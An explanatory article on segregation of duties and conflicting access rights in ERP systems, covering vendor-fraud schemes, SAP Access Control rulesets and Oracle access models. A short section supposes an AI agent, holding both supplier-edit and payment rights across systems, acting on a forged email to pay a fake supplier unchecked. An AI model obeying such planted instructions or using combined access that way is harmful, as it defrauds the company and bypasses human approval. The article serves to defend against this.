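# Conflicting access rights in ERP systems when AI agents have broad connectors

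## Why some access rights must not be combined

Segregation of duties (SoD) is the rule that no single person should control enough steps of a business process to commit a fraud, or make an error, and then hide it. For example, one clerk writes the checks and another compares the check book with the bank statement. *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, by the accounting and advisory firm BDO, describes the aim as stopping any one person from starting, approving, carrying out and concealing a transaction.

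The rule that duties should be divided among employees is older than computers, but companies now apply it mostly in software. A large company usually records its purchasing, accounting, payroll and stock in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, such as those sold by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. What employees can do depends on their accounts' access rights, so the company has to divide those rights in order to divide the duties. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells federal agencies in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* that a system should restrict users to the functions that match their assigned responsibilities, and that one individual should not control all the critical stages of a process.

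### One purchase, from supplier to payment

Suppose a company buys forty office chairs from a seller it has never used before. The purchase goes through five steps.

1. An employee creates a supplier record, which holds the seller's name, address and bank account.
2. A buyer places a purchase order for forty chairs at $200 each.
3. A warehouse clerk counts the chairs when they arrive and records a goods receipt for forty.
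4. The seller sends an invoice for $8,000. An accounts clerk enters it, and the ERP system compares it with the order and the receipt.
5. A manager approves the payment, and the system sends $8,000 to the bank account in the supplier record.

Everyone after the first step relies on someone else's work. The manager at the end sees a supplier that is already on file and an invoice that matches the other documents, and does not normally call the bank to ask who owns the account.

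An employee who can both register suppliers and approve invoices can make the company pay a fake supplier. The employee registers a company that exists only on paper, with a bank account that the employee controls, and sends in an invoice for $4,800 of consulting. Consulting involves no goods for a warehouse to count, and many companies pay for services without a purchase order. The accounts clerk enters the invoice in good faith because the supplier is on file. The invoice then goes for approval to the same employee, the only person who knows that the supplier is fake. Nobody else has broken a rule, and the books show an ordinary purchase.

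A less noticeable version of this fraud uses a genuine supplier. The employee changes the bank account on the supplier's record, approves a genuine invoice, and changes the account back after the payment has gone out. The fraud can stay hidden until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

Amazon paid out about $9.4 million in a fraud of the first kind. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia describes the scheme in *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years* (2023). Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at a warehouse near Atlanta, had the authority to approve both new vendors and the payment of their invoices. She gave details of fake vendors to subordinates, who entered them into Amazon's vendor system without knowing about the scheme. She approved the vendors, then she and her accomplices submitted invoices for goods and services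 that nobody had supplied, and she approved those too. Fox Business reports more than 1,000 such invoices in *Atlanta woman who ripped off Amazon for nearly $10M*.

Wortham did not have to enter a supplier herself, because her staff did it for her. A check for people who can both enter a supplier and approve a payment could therefore have missed her. The dangerous right on the supplier side was the right to approve suppliers, so access rules have to cover it explicitly.

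### Roles, entitlements and the conflict matrix

An entitlement is a right to see or do something in a system, such as opening a supplier record, changing the bank account in it, or releasing a payment. Administrators usually bundle entitlements into roles, such as "accounts payable clerk", and assign the roles to employees' accounts. This saves a lot of work but can make conflicts harder to see. A manager who requests two roles for a new employee sees only two job titles, even if an entitlement in one role conflicts with an entitlement in the other.

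A toxic combination is a set of two or more access rights that are acceptable separately but break segregation of duties when one identity (the person, agent or program behind one or more accounts) holds them all. SAP's *Building a Rule Set*, a training lesson for administrators, gives the example of a user who can both maintain vendor master data (supplier records) and initiate payment runs. It also gives two payroll examples. An employee who can change salary data and process the payroll can award themselves a raise, and one who can enter false working hours and process the payroll can collect pay for time they never worked. Some rights are dangerous enough to need monitoring on their own, and SAP lists these separately as critical.

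Companies record their toxic combinations in a conflict matrix, a grid with the same duties along both sides and a mark for each pair that must be kept separate. Here is a small one for the chair purchase.

| | Place purchase orders | Record goods receipts | Enter invoices | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maintain supplier records** | Conflict | – | Conflict | Conflict |
| **Place purchase orders** | | Conflict | – | Conflict |
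| **Record goods receipts** | | | Conflict | – |
| **Enter invoices** | | | | Conflict |

Each mark stands for a particular fraud. A buyer who also records goods receipts can order forty chairs, take ten home and confirm that all forty arrived. Someone who enters invoices and approves payments can enter the same invoice twice and approve both payments. A buyer who approves payments can agree to an inflated price with a friend's company, and nobody else will check the price before payment.

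Leaving a pair unmarked is a judgment, and another company might well mark it. Letting the same user place orders and enter invoices looks tolerable for chairs, because a warehouse clerk still has to count them and a manager still has to approve the payment. With consulting there is nothing to count, so a company that buys mostly services has good reason to mark that pair too.

A person can check the ten pairs that five duties make by hand, but fifty duties make 1,225 pairs, and a system may offer several ways to perform each duty. So companies store the matrix as a ruleset, which lists toxic combinations and critical rights, and use an access-risk tool to compare it with the rights that every identity holds. SAP's tool, for instance, breaks each duty down into the actions and permissions needed to perform it.

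### Holding a conflict, using it, and catching it in time

A ruleset normally tests what people *could* do with their access rights. When the tool reports that an employee can both maintain suppliers and approve payments, the employee may never have done either. They may, for example, have moved from purchasing to accounts two years ago without anyone removing the old role. The conflict is a reason to remove one of the rights, but it is not evidence of fraud.

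To learn whether someone has used conflicting rights, a company needs a record of activity as well as a list of rights. SAP's access-risk tool can collect data on what users do and raise an alert when someone exercises conflicting or critical access. Someone still has to interpret the alert. For example, an employee who created supplier A and approved a payment to supplier B has exercised two conflicting rights, but has not yet paid a supplier they created. The alert is more significant when both steps involve the same supplier.

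A test of rights flags people who have done nothing wrong, often so many that it is hard to decide which conflicts to deal with first. BDO advises ranking conflicts by the money at stake, the exposure to fraud and the volume of transactions. A test of activity gives a shorter and more alarming list, but it doesn't detect a dangerous pair of rights until someone uses them.

A company can *prevent* a conflict by running the ruleset on an access request and refusing or changing the request before anyone receives the rights. It can *detect* existing conflicts through alerts or periodic reviews of everyone's access. The 2025 revision of GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* emphasizes giving preventive controls priority. Detection is still necessary because reorganizations, system updates and temporary access keep creating conflicts between reviews.

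Sometimes a company accepts a conflict. An office with only two people cannot divide the five duties in the matrix without giving someone a marked pair, because maintaining suppliers, placing orders and approving payments all conflict with one another. It can adopt a mitigating control, which is a check that the company accepts in place of removing the conflict, such as a monthly review of all payments by a manager from another department. The employee still holds both rights, so the protection depends on someone doing the review properly every month.

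### How much workplace fraud comes down to weak controls

The best-known figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For the newest edition of its *Report to the Nations* (2026), the ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online from July to September 2025. It asked each to describe the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024, provided that the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable, and these cover 143 countries and territories.

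In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33% of cases. They named the override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Together, these three weaknesses account for 70% of all cases.

Each examiner picked their largest case, so the survey probably underrepresents small frauds, and it excludes those that nobody discovered. "Lack of internal controls" also covers much more than segregation of duties, for which the survey has no separate figure, so the results do not show that a third of workplace fraud comes from toxic combinations. They do show that the examiners judged missing or bypassed controls to be the main weakness in about half of these cases.

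The survey found billing schemes, in which an employee causes the employer to pay a false, inflated or personal invoice, in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000. The schemes had run for a median of 14 months before anyone detected them. That delay is a fair argument for prevention, since a yearly access review could happen months after the payments began.

Dividing duties forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice to commit fraud, and some do. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two, and $324,000 with three or more. The Amazon fraud belongs in the last group. According to the same U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* (2026), a second Amazon employee helped Wortham approve the fake vendors. But recruiting an accomplice is risky because the colleague may refuse and report the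 offer, and an employee who holds both rights avoids that risk.

### Where AI agents come in

So far the holder of the rights has been a person, but increasingly it can also be an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that receives a goal in ordinary words, works out the steps, and carries them out by calling other software. It reads or changes data in another system through a link called an agent connector. Some agents, called embedded assistants, come from the ERP vendor as part of its product, such as SAP's Joule. A company can also build its own agent, or buy one from another supplier, and connect it to the ERP system as well as to the company's email, purchasing software and bank.

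An agent can cause the losses that segregation of duties is meant to prevent even if it has no motive. The subordinates who entered the fake vendors at Amazon had no motive either and did what their manager asked. An agent could do the same in response to a forged email or a careless instruction. If it can also approve payments, the request may never reach a second person who could question it.

A company that checks each of its systems separately for conflicting access rights can miss a conflict that spans two of them. Suppose it keeps supplier records in one vendor's purchasing software, releases payments from another vendor's ERP system, and connects a single agent to both. The agent corrects supplier details, including bank accounts, in the purchasing software and approves routine invoices for payment in the ERP system. A check of the purchasing software finds an account that can edit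 supplier records but not pay anyone, and a check of the ERP system finds an account that can approve payments but not edit supplier records. Both results are correct, but the agent uses both accounts, so it can carry out the first and last steps of a purchase on its own. BDO warns of the same gap with human users, who may have no conflict within any one system yet influence several stages of a process across them. The gap deserves a closer look with agents because companies often install them to work across systems.

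## How SAP Access Control finds conflicting rights

A conflict matrix pairs duties, such as maintaining supplier records and entering invoices, but an SAP system grants rights to start particular programs and do particular things inside them. So before SAP Access Control, SAP's access-risk tool, can check anyone's access, someone has to list the programs that perform each duty. These lists make up most of a ruleset.

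Mainstream maintenance for SAP Access Control 12.0 ends in 2027. ERP Today's *SAP GRC for SAP HANA Update Signals Real-Time Processing Shift* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected general release date for the successor, which keeps Access Control as a core module. SAP also sells a cloud product, SAP Cloud Identity Access Governance, which identifies risks by the same method, according to *Rulesets in SAP Access Control*, an article from SAP PRESS, a publisher of books on SAP software.

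### The parts of a ruleset

A ruleset contains access risks, an access risk contains functions, and a function contains actions and their permissions. Mastering SAP's *Combat access risk violations in your SAP ABAP back end system*, a guide for administrators, builds a small ruleset for the danger that someone invents a supplier and then places an order with it:

- Ruleset: RISKTERM
  - Access risk: create or change a fictitious supplier and create a purchase order for it
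    - Function 1: maintain supplier master data
      - Actions: XK01 (create supplier), XK02 (change supplier)
    - Function 2: maintain purchase orders
      - Actions: ME21N (create order), ME22N (change order)

A function represents a business task and should list every action that would let a user perform it. SAP accepts four kinds of action. A transaction code, such as ME21N, opens a program in SAP's traditional interface. Web Dynpro applications and the newer Fiori apps run in a web browser. An OData service is a web interface that lets other software read or change SAP data without opening a screen.

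A single task can often be done in more than one of these ways. If a function lists only transaction codes, the test will miss a user who changes a supplier record in a Fiori app or a program that changes it through an OData service. Missing the program matters more once AI agents are involved, because an agent does not need a screen.

A user who can start an action usually needs further authorizations to complete it. SAP systems check these authorizations, which consist of authorization objects with fields and permitted values. For example, transaction SU01 is used to maintain user accounts. SAP PRESS explains that SU01 counts as dangerous only if the user also has the authorization object S_USER_GRP with the value 01 (create), 02 (change), 05 (lock) or 06 (delete) in its activity field. Someone who has only the value 03 (display) can open SU01 and view an account but can't change it. The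 function for user maintenance therefore stores SU01 as an action and the four values as its permission.

Every action and permission also has a status, and the tool uses only the active ones. In Mastering SAP's example, the permissions start out inactive and the administrator activates each one that has a value. If an action is left inactive by mistake, the tool doesn't test for it and misses people who use it. If an action has several permissions and one is left inactive, the test has one condition fewer, so the tool flags too many people. The function also ties each entry to a group of connected systems, and a scope setting determines whether the function can be part of a risk that spans several systems.

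Few companies write all this from scratch. SAP delivers standard rulesets for products such as S/4HANA, its current ERP system, but calls them templates and expects customers to adapt them. SAP PRESS reports that SAP advises customers to leave the delivered entries alone and create custom functions and risks with names that begin with Z. The company can then import a newer version of the standard ruleset and compare it with its own. Adapting the ruleset takes work. For example, if a company has written its own program for changing suppliers, the standard ruleset won't include it, and the tool won't check it until someone adds it to the right function.

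SAP Access Control supports three types of risk:

- An SoD risk contains two or more conflicting functions.
- A critical action risk contains a single function that is dangerous on its own. SAP's *Preparing the Setup of Access Analysis Service*, a lesson on the cloud product, gives the example of configuring a production system.
- A critical permission risk also contains a single function, but that function lists only permissions and no actions. The same lesson suggests the right to administer background jobs, which some companies regard as critical.

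### The test for a violation

Suppose an SoD risk *R* consists of the functions *F₁*, *F₂*, …, *Fₙ*. An identity violates *R* if, for every one of these functions, it holds at least one of the function's actions together with the permissions that the action requires. In symbols, for an identity *u*:

*u* violates *R* ⇔ for every *F* in *R* there is an action *a* in *F* such that *u* can start *a* and *u* satisfies *P*(*a*)

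*P*(*a*) stands for the permission conditions that the function stores for action *a*. For SU01, a user meets the condition by having any one of the four activity values.

Two examples show how the test works on Mastering SAP's small ruleset. Dana can change suppliers with XK02 and create orders with ME21N, and has the permissions for both. She violates the risk because she has one action from each function. Erik can create suppliers with XK01 and change them with XK02, and has no access to purchase orders. He also has two of the four actions, but they belong to the same function, so he doesn't violate the risk.

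When SAP Access Control tests a user, it checks all their roles together. Dana may have received XK02 in one role and ME21N in another, and each role would pass if tested alone. Testing every role separately therefore can't rule out conflicts for people who have several. The tool can test users, roles, profiles (the technical bundles of authorizations that roles generate) and the HR positions through which employees receive access indirectly.

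A risk with three functions flags only identities that can perform all three. To flag identities that can perform any two of them, a company has to define three risks, one for each pair.

### How many rules one risk produces

The tool does not work from the functions directly. It first generates rules, each of which is one specific combination of actions that would violate a risk. The supplier and purchase order example produces four:

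| | ME21N (create order) | ME22N (change order) |
|---|---|---|
| **XK01 (create supplier)** | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| **XK02 (change supplier)** | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |

The number of action-level rules for a risk is the product of the number of actions in each function, here 2 × 2 = 4, so it grows quickly. A risk with three functions of 12, 8 and 5 actions would produce 12 × 8 × 5 = 480 rules. If the company defined each pair of functions as a separate risk instead, it would get 12 × 8 + 12 × 5 + 8 × 5 = 196 rules. These three risks would catch everyone the single risk catches, as well as people who have only two of the three functions.

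Adding one action to the first function raises the 480 rules to 13 × 8 × 5 = 520. A function can belong to several risks, so the same edit may also create rules for other risks. If another risk combines this function with one that has 20 actions, that risk grows from 240 rules to 260. These figures count only combinations of actions. SAP PRESS notes that the total also depends on the combinations of permissions and field values in each function, so the number of permission-level rules can be much higher.

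The analysis uses the generated rules, so a change to a function or risk has no effect until someone regenerates the rules. Suppose a new Fiori app can change supplier records, and an administrator adds it to the supplier function on Monday. If the generation job doesn't run until Friday, analyses from Monday to Thursday won't flag a user who can change suppliers only through that app, even though the function looks complete on the screen. SAP PRESS recommends scheduling the job to run frequently.

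### Starting a program and being able to use it

An administrator can run an analysis at the action level or the permission level. An action-level analysis checks only whether the user can start the conflicting actions, while a permission-level analysis also checks whether the user has the authorization values needed to carry them out.

A company may define a risk that combines user maintenance with role maintenance. If the employee who can only view accounts in SU01 can also maintain roles, an action-level analysis reports a conflict. A permission-level analysis doesn't, because the value 03 is not among the four values that the function stores. The action-level result is a false positive, meaning a reported conflict that the user could not use.

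Permission-level analysis gives shorter and more accurate lists, provided that the stored permissions are right. If someone enters the value 1 where the system uses 01, the condition matches nobody and the report misses real conflicts. An action-level analysis would still find them. It is less precise, but it depends on fewer entries that could be wrong, so it is a useful cross-check. If a user appears only at action level, an administrator can look for the limit on their authorizations that should explain the difference.

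### A conflict that spans two companies

The report can contain false positives even when the permissions are correct, because many corporate groups run several companies in one SAP system. Each company has a company code and keeps its own books. SAP PRESS gives an example with two company codes, 1000 and 2000.

One role, Z_ROLE_A_1000, lets its holder post supplier invoices with transaction FB60 in company code 1000. Another, Z_ROLE_B_2000, lets its holder change supplier records with FK02 in company code 2000. The ruleset classifies being able to both post invoices and change supplier records as a segregation of duties (SoD) risk.

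Anna has both roles. The test runs as follows:

1. For the invoice function, Anna can start FB60 and has the permission to post.
2. For the supplier function, she can start FK02 and has the permission to change records.
3. She has a complete action from both functions, so the tool reports a conflict.

But Anna can post invoices only in company 1000 and change suppliers only in company 2000, so she can't do both in the same company. The ordinary test missed this because it checked only whether she could do each task in some company.

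An organizational rule adds that condition. SAP's *Using Organizational Rules*, written for the old release 5.3, describes how to set one up. The administrator switches on the organizational field in the functions' permissions, then creates a rule that names the risk and the organizational values to test. The field can hold a placeholder that begins with a dollar sign, which the system replaces with the rule's value during the analysis. With the value 1000, the tool checks whether Anna can both post invoices and change suppliers in 1000. She can't change suppliers there, so it reports no conflict. With the value 2000, she can't post invoices, so it again reports none.

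The other employees in this table are invented, to show what happens in less tidy cases.

| Employee | Changes suppliers (FK02) in | Posts invoices (FB60) in | Ordinary analysis | Organizational rule for 1000 only | Organizational rules for 1000 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2000 | 1000 | Conflict | None | None |
| Ben | 2000 | 1000 and 2000 | Conflict | None | Conflict in 2000 |
| Carla | 2000 | – | None | None | None |

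Ben has a real conflict in company 2000. If the administrator writes a rule for company 1000 but forgets one for company 2000, the report clears him along with Anna. SAP's *Organization Rules* warns of this kind of mistake and says it is much better to report too many conflicts than too few. SAP recommends these rules only for exceptions, and only where the company has deliberately divided duties by organizational unit. Its example is a shared service center whose staff process invoices and create payments, but never both for the same unit. The rules also slow the analysis down considerably.

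Anna's clean result is safe only if the two companies do not share the relevant supplier details. If both use the same bank account record to pay a supplier, changing the account for company 2000 also changes it for company 1000, where Anna can post the invoice. The organizational rule would then hide a conflict that the ordinary analysis had correctly found. Whoever writes the rule has to know how the company stores its supplier data as well as who has which role.

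A restriction can also lie outside the authorizations. If the system checks a table to stop a user from doing something, the ordinary analysis can't take that check into account and may report a false positive. SAP provides supplementary rules that add this information to the analysis and remove the false positive. An administrator has to switch them on in the tool's settings.

### Testing access before anyone receives it

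An ordinary analysis describes the access that people already have. For users and roles, an ad-hoc report and the dashboards can give different results. SAP's *Analyzing Access Risks* explains that the report uses current data from the connected systems, while the dashboards show the most recent batch run. If an administrator gave someone a conflicting role this morning and the last batch ran on Sunday, the dashboards won't show the conflict.

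A simulation checks access before anyone grants it. The administrator selects a user or role, adds the proposed actions, roles or profiles, and sees which risks would result. If someone had simulated adding Z_ROLE_B_2000 to Anna's account, they would have seen the conflict between FK02 and FB60 before she received the role and had time to decide whether it was real.

SAP's *Risk Analysis Command Options*, also for release 5.3, describes an option to show only the risks that the simulated change would add. This option makes the report easier to read but can mislead an approver who doesn't know it is on. If a user already has six conflicts and the new role adds none, the report is empty even though the six conflicts remain.

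Both checks depend on someone running them. An administrator can also change or assign a role directly in the ERP system, without going through Access Control. Risk Terminator, an optional component that runs in the ERP system, starts an analysis when an administrator uses transaction PFCG to build or assign roles, SU01 to change one user, or SU10 to change many users at once. If the change would violate the ruleset, a window shows the conflicts.

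*Risk terminator* (2016), a post on SAP's community blog, describes an administrator who creates a role called Master Data Officer by combining two smaller roles. One gives access to FK02, for changing supplier records. The other gives access to FK08, which a second person uses to confirm sensitive changes, such as new bank details. Someone with both could change a supplier's bank account and confirm the change themselves. Risk Terminator reports the conflict, and the administrator gives the confirmation role to someone else in finance.

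Judging by its settings, Risk Terminator probably falls short of SAP PRESS's claim that it makes it possible to keep SAP systems free of risk. Four settings switch on its checks, one for role building and three for the different ways of assigning roles. In Mastering SAP's guide to release 10.0, all four are off by default. Another setting selects the ruleset, and the tool misses violations of any other ruleset. The ruleset selected in the guide contains only the risk about fictitious suppliers, which is fine for a demonstration but would catch very little in a real company.

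When the check finds a conflict, the administrator can often proceed anyway. One setting stops administrators from generating a role that contains a violation, but the guide lists no equivalent for assigning a role to a user. For that case, Mastering SAP shows the administrator clicking to continue, entering a short reason such as "Organization Structure Limitation", and saving the conflicting assignment. The company then has a record of who accepted the conflict and why, and can set the system to email the role's owner.

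Risk Terminator also runs only when someone changes a role or an assignment. If the company adds a new risk to its ruleset, the tool doesn't flag people who already have the conflicting rights. The company has to run a new analysis of all users to find them.

### Accepting a conflict with a mitigating control

When an analysis finds a real conflict, the company can remove one of the rights or assign a mitigating control. SAP's lesson on its cloud product puts removal first. The administrator looks for roles the user could do without, such as ones they never use, and assigns a control only for the risks that remain.

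The assignment links a control to a specific risk and user. Suppose Ben's company is too small to give his supplier work to anyone else. It could define a control in which the finance director each month compares every change to a bank account in company 2000 with a letter from the supplier. It could then assign that control to Ben for the risk of combining FK02 and FB60. The control has an owner, who is responsible for its content, and a monitor, who must check that it works.

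In the cloud product, the monitoring then runs in a cycle. A scheduled job lists the controls due for review. The monitor tests each one and documents whether it passed, and the compliance team can follow the reviews in a report. The software can show that the finance director recorded a pass in March, but not whether the director read the letters.

Assigning a control can also change what the reports show. SAP's release 5.3 has an option to exclude mitigated risks from an analysis. When it is on, Ben no longer appears in the list, although he can still change a supplier and post its invoice. The cloud product can also calculate a risk score for each user, though this feature is off by default. The score adds up the user's total roles, used roles and risks, then subtracts the mitigated risks. If a company gives these items equal weight, four risks with controls add nothing to the score. This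 is reasonable if the controls work, but too generous if nobody has tested them for a year.

Readers therefore need to know whether a report includes mitigated conflicts, because a summary page can look the same whether a company has no conflicts or only mitigated ones. SAP also provides separate reports on mitigating controls and on invalid mitigating controls, so a company can see which conflicts it has accepted and whether the control assignments still make sense.

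### Which accounts an analysis covers

These tests apply only to the accounts included in the analysis. SAP systems have five types of user account, which the identity-software company One Identity lists as follows.

| Type | Letter | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dialog | A | A user who works with the system interactively |
| System | B | Jobs that run in the background inside one system |
| Communication | C | Data exchange between separate systems, with nobody working at a screen |
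| Service | S | A shared account, for example for anonymous access |
| Reference | L | A source of additional permissions for other users |

People outside SAP use "service account" for any account that belongs to software. In SAP, such an account may well be of type System or Communication, while type Service means a shared account. One Identity advises heavily restricting the permissions of Service accounts.

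SAP's documentation lists user type among the criteria an administrator can choose for an analysis, so the tool can test technical users as well as people. Setting 1026, "Default user type for risk analysis", determines whether it does so by default. According to an administrator's reply to Melvin (2012) on SAP's community forum, the setting is usually Dialog. If so, someone has to include service accounts deliberately, by changing the setting or choosing other user types for the analysis.

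SailPoint's *Excel User Reports* describes a similar default in a competing tool, whose report on users' conflicts includes only dialog users unless the administrator selects other types. This default makes sense because these tools were developed around the risk of employee fraud, and technical accounts often have broad rights that would fill a report with conflicts no employee could readily use. That reasoning is weaker for an AI agent's account, because the agent acts on instructions from employees and from the documents it reads.

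The filter has not always worked, and most complaints are about unwanted technical accounts in the results. Krysta (2015) found non-dialog users in the results of a test system, probably after running the analysis without specifying a user type. The advice was to set parameter 1026 to A and also select Dialog when running the analysis. Ravi (2015) selected Dialog for a batch analysis in release 10.1 and still saw system users on the dashboard. SAP's support note *Risk analysis showing "Service" type user even with dialog users selection* covers the same kind of problem in releases 10.0 and 10.1.

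A company can't tell from the setting alone which accounts its reports cover. The batch run may include a service account that the ad-hoc report leaves out, or the other way round. Administrators can also exclude particular users, user groups, roles and profiles from the batch analysis, whatever their type. According to SAP's documentation for release 5.3, the management report shows how many it left out, and comparing the number of accounts analyzed with the number in the system is a quick way to notice a gap.

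An administrator can check a single agent more directly by analyzing its account by name. SAP's *Risk Analysis*, a support note covering releases 10.0 to 12.0, explains that the tool does not check the user type when an administrator analyzes a single user ID, so the result appears even if the type is outside the selected criteria. SAP treats this as a problem to explain, but it is useful for checking agents. Searching by exact name can also find new accounts. In an SAP example from release 5.3, an administrator had created an account in the ERP system but not yet synchronized it with the tool. A search over an alphabetical range of names missed the account, but a search for its exact name found it. This check requires the administrator to know that the agent's account exists and what it is called.

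## How Oracle and Microsoft tools find conflicting rights

Oracle and Microsoft customers face the same frauds as SAP customers, but their tools use different terms for access. Oracle's Advanced Access Controls checks roles and privileges for conflicts, mainly in Oracle's cloud applications. Microsoft's ERP system, Dynamics 365 Finance, includes a simpler check that compares duties, which are broader bundles of rights.

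### The parts of an Oracle access model

Oracle's counterpart to an SAP access risk is an access model, which *Oracle Fusion Cloud Risk Management Using Advanced Controls* (Christie, 2026) describes as a set of filters that select users by their access points. An access point is a role or privilege that lets a user work with data. A privilege covers a particular task, such as maintaining a supplier, while a role bundles privileges and often contains other roles.

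Several access points may allow the same task, so a company can group related access points into a named set. Oracle calls this set an entitlement, a narrower use of the word than usual. It is similar in purpose to a function in SAP's ruleset. A filter can name a single access point or an entitlement. If it names an entitlement, it selects every user who has at least one access point in the set.

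Filters stacked vertically on the screen are joined by AND, so a user must match every level. Filters placed side by side are joined by OR, so a user needs to match only one. A model with two or more levels detects segregation of duties conflicts, while a model with one level detects access that is risky on its own, such as a super-user role.

### The supplier and payment conflict as a model

Oracle supplies ready-made models, including one named "5980: Create Suppliers and Create Payments", which appears in Protiviti's *Oracle Risk Management Cloud* (2021), an article by a consulting firm. An administrator could build a small version of it like this:

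1. Create an Oracle entitlement named "Change suppliers". Add the privileges Maintain Supplier (POZ_MAINTAIN_SUPPLIER_PRIV), Maintain Supplier Site (POZ_MAINTAIN_SUPPLIER_SITES_PRIV) and Manage Supplier Profile by REST Service.
2. Create a second Oracle entitlement named "Create payments". Add the role Payables Payment Creation, which lets its holder submit payments.
3. Add a filter for "Change suppliers", then one for "Create payments". Oracle puts each new filter below the last, so the two have an AND relationship.
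4. Run the model. It returns users who have at least one access point from each Oracle entitlement.

This version misses an employee who can't maintain suppliers but can change their bank accounts. Oracle has a separate role for that, Payee Bank Account Management. The administrator can add a filter for this role and drag it next to the first one:

(Change suppliers OR Payee Bank Account Management) AND Create payments

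Adding the role to the "Change suppliers" entitlement would select the same people here, but it would also change every other model that uses that entitlement.

The third privilege in step 1 matters most for software. A REST service, like SAP's OData services, is a web interface for other programs. According to Protiviti, Oracle added this privilege to its Create Suppliers entitlement only in release 20D, in October 2020, and the change affected seven ready-made models. Until then, those models could have missed an account that could change suppliers only through the web service.

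An Oracle entitlement matches a user who has any one of its access points, so it can't be used to test whether someone has two privileges that a task requires together. Oracle encountered this problem with a model that finds people who can load personnel data from spreadsheets. The model originally tested for one privilege. Oracle's *Revised Models in Content Library* explains that loading the data requires two access points, so Oracle replaced the single test with two filters joined by AND.

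### Limits on size and mistakes that spread

A model can contain at most three filters that name Oracle entitlements, but any number that name single access points. The limit protects performance because the tool has to analyze every combination. In Christie's example, three Oracle entitlements with 30 access points each produce 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 combinations. A fourth entitlement of the same size would raise that to 810,000.

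Before release 20D, an Oracle model could test for only two rights at once. To find people who could enter purchase orders, invoices and payments, a company had to change its ruleset or run two models and compare the results. Protiviti expects models that test for three rights to produce fewer false positives. But, as in SAP's tool, a test for three rights does not flag anyone who has only two of them.

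Sharing an Oracle entitlement between models saves work, but an error in it affects every model that uses it. Another of Oracle's *Revised Models in Content Library* notes corrects an entitlement for importing accounting transactions that contained the wrong privilege, an error that affected 33 ready-made models. Companies that had already imported the entitlement could not fix it by importing the models again, because the import skips entitlements that already exist. They had to read the note and edit their copies by hand.

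### Conditions that narrow the results

After the access filters find the relevant role assignments, condition filters can exclude some of them. For example, "Business Unit Equals Consumer Electronics" keeps only records from that unit. If a model has several condition filters, they are combined with OR, so a record stays in the results if any one of them selects it.

This causes trouble with negative conditions. Suppose an administrator wants to leave two business units, Consumer Electronics and Database Servers, out of the analysis. Christie shows that two separate "does not contain" filters defeat each other:

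| Business unit in the record | "Does not contain Consumer Electronics" | "Does not contain Database Servers" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Electronics | Drops | Keeps | Stays in the results |
| Database Servers | Keeps | Drops | Stays in the results |
| Any other unit | Keeps | Keeps | Stays in the results |

The administrator should instead use a single filter, "Business Unit Matches none of Consumer Electronics, Database Servers".

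That mistake leaves too many records in the results, so someone will probably notice it. But "does not contain" can also remove records silently. For example, the condition "Asset Book does not contain ABC" also drops every record that has no asset book. The damage is greater in a global condition, which applies to every model that uses the same data source, and Christie advises using "contains" and "does not contain" there rarely, if ever.

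The condition "Within Same Business Unit Equals Yes" keeps a conflict only if the user has both rights in the same unit. This is similar to SAP's organizational rules. It would clear Anna, whose two rights are in different companies, but still report Ben. Setting the condition to "No" keeps only conflicts that span units. Because one condition covers every unit, an administrator can't forget a unit, which can happen with SAP's rules.

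The condition relies on the business units recorded for each role assignment, but a user's real access can be wider. In one of Christie's examples, a user has a receivables role limited to a Brazilian unit and a payables role limited to an Italian one. Other security settings let the user see payables invoices for both units. A model that relies on the recorded limits could therefore miss a real conflict.

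### Oracle's "procurement agents" are people

Oracle's documentation often mentions procurement agents. These are people the company has authorized to do certain purchasing work in a business unit, not AI agents.

Some purchasing privileges have no effect unless the user is also a procurement agent with the matching "action". The Maintain Supplier privilege, for example, requires the Manage Suppliers action. Access models leave out users who have the privilege without the action, since they can't use it. So an employee can acquire a conflict without any change to their roles if someone makes them a procurement agent.

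The models do not check which business unit an action applies to. Christie describes a user who can create purchase agreements only in unit BU1 and supplier invoices only in BU2. The "within same business unit" condition should exclude her, but the model still reports her.

### From user to role to privilege

Each row of a model's results shows one path by which a user reaches one of the conflicting access points, so a single conflict takes up at least two rows. The rows below show two invented employees with Oracle's own roles.

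| User | Path to the access point | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | Supplier Manager > Payee Bank Account Management | Payables Payment Creation |
| Farah | Accounts Payable Payment Supervisor > Payables Payment Creation | Payee Bank Account Management |
| George | Accounts Payable Supervisor > Payee Bank Account Management | Payables Payment Creation |
| George | Accounts Payable Supervisor > Payables Payment Creation | Payee Bank Account Management |

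Farah's conflict comes from two roles, so the company can resolve it by removing one. George has only one role, but Oracle's *Accounts Payable Supervisor (Job Role)* lists both access points in it. Removing that role would end all his accounts payable work, so the company would have to build a narrower version. A checkbox limits the results to conflicts within a single role, which helps to find roles that need redesigning.

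The path also helps to identify false positives, because the same privilege can be harmless or dangerous depending on how the user gets it. In Christie's example from personnel records, a user who gets the privilege Manage Work Terms and Assignment through the role View Work Terms and Assignment can only read the data. Through another role, the same privilege lets the user change it. The model finds the privilege in both cases, so it reports a conflict each time. SAP's permission-level analysis avoids this kind of error by checking whether the stored value allows display or change.

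In Oracle's tool, an administrator has to find the harmless path, save that exact path as a "user-defined access point", and write a condition that drops it from the results. If there are several such paths, the administrator can collect them in one Oracle entitlement and exclude them all with one condition, which keeps negative filters from cancelling each other out. Excluding the read-only role by name is quicker, but drops every path that includes the role.

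Local settings can also make a reported conflict harmless, for example if a company has hidden the bank accounts tab on the supplier page. Before excluding such a path, the administrator should check that the setting also blocks changes made through a web service, because hiding a tab may not stop a program that doesn't use the page.

### Temporary results and lasting incidents

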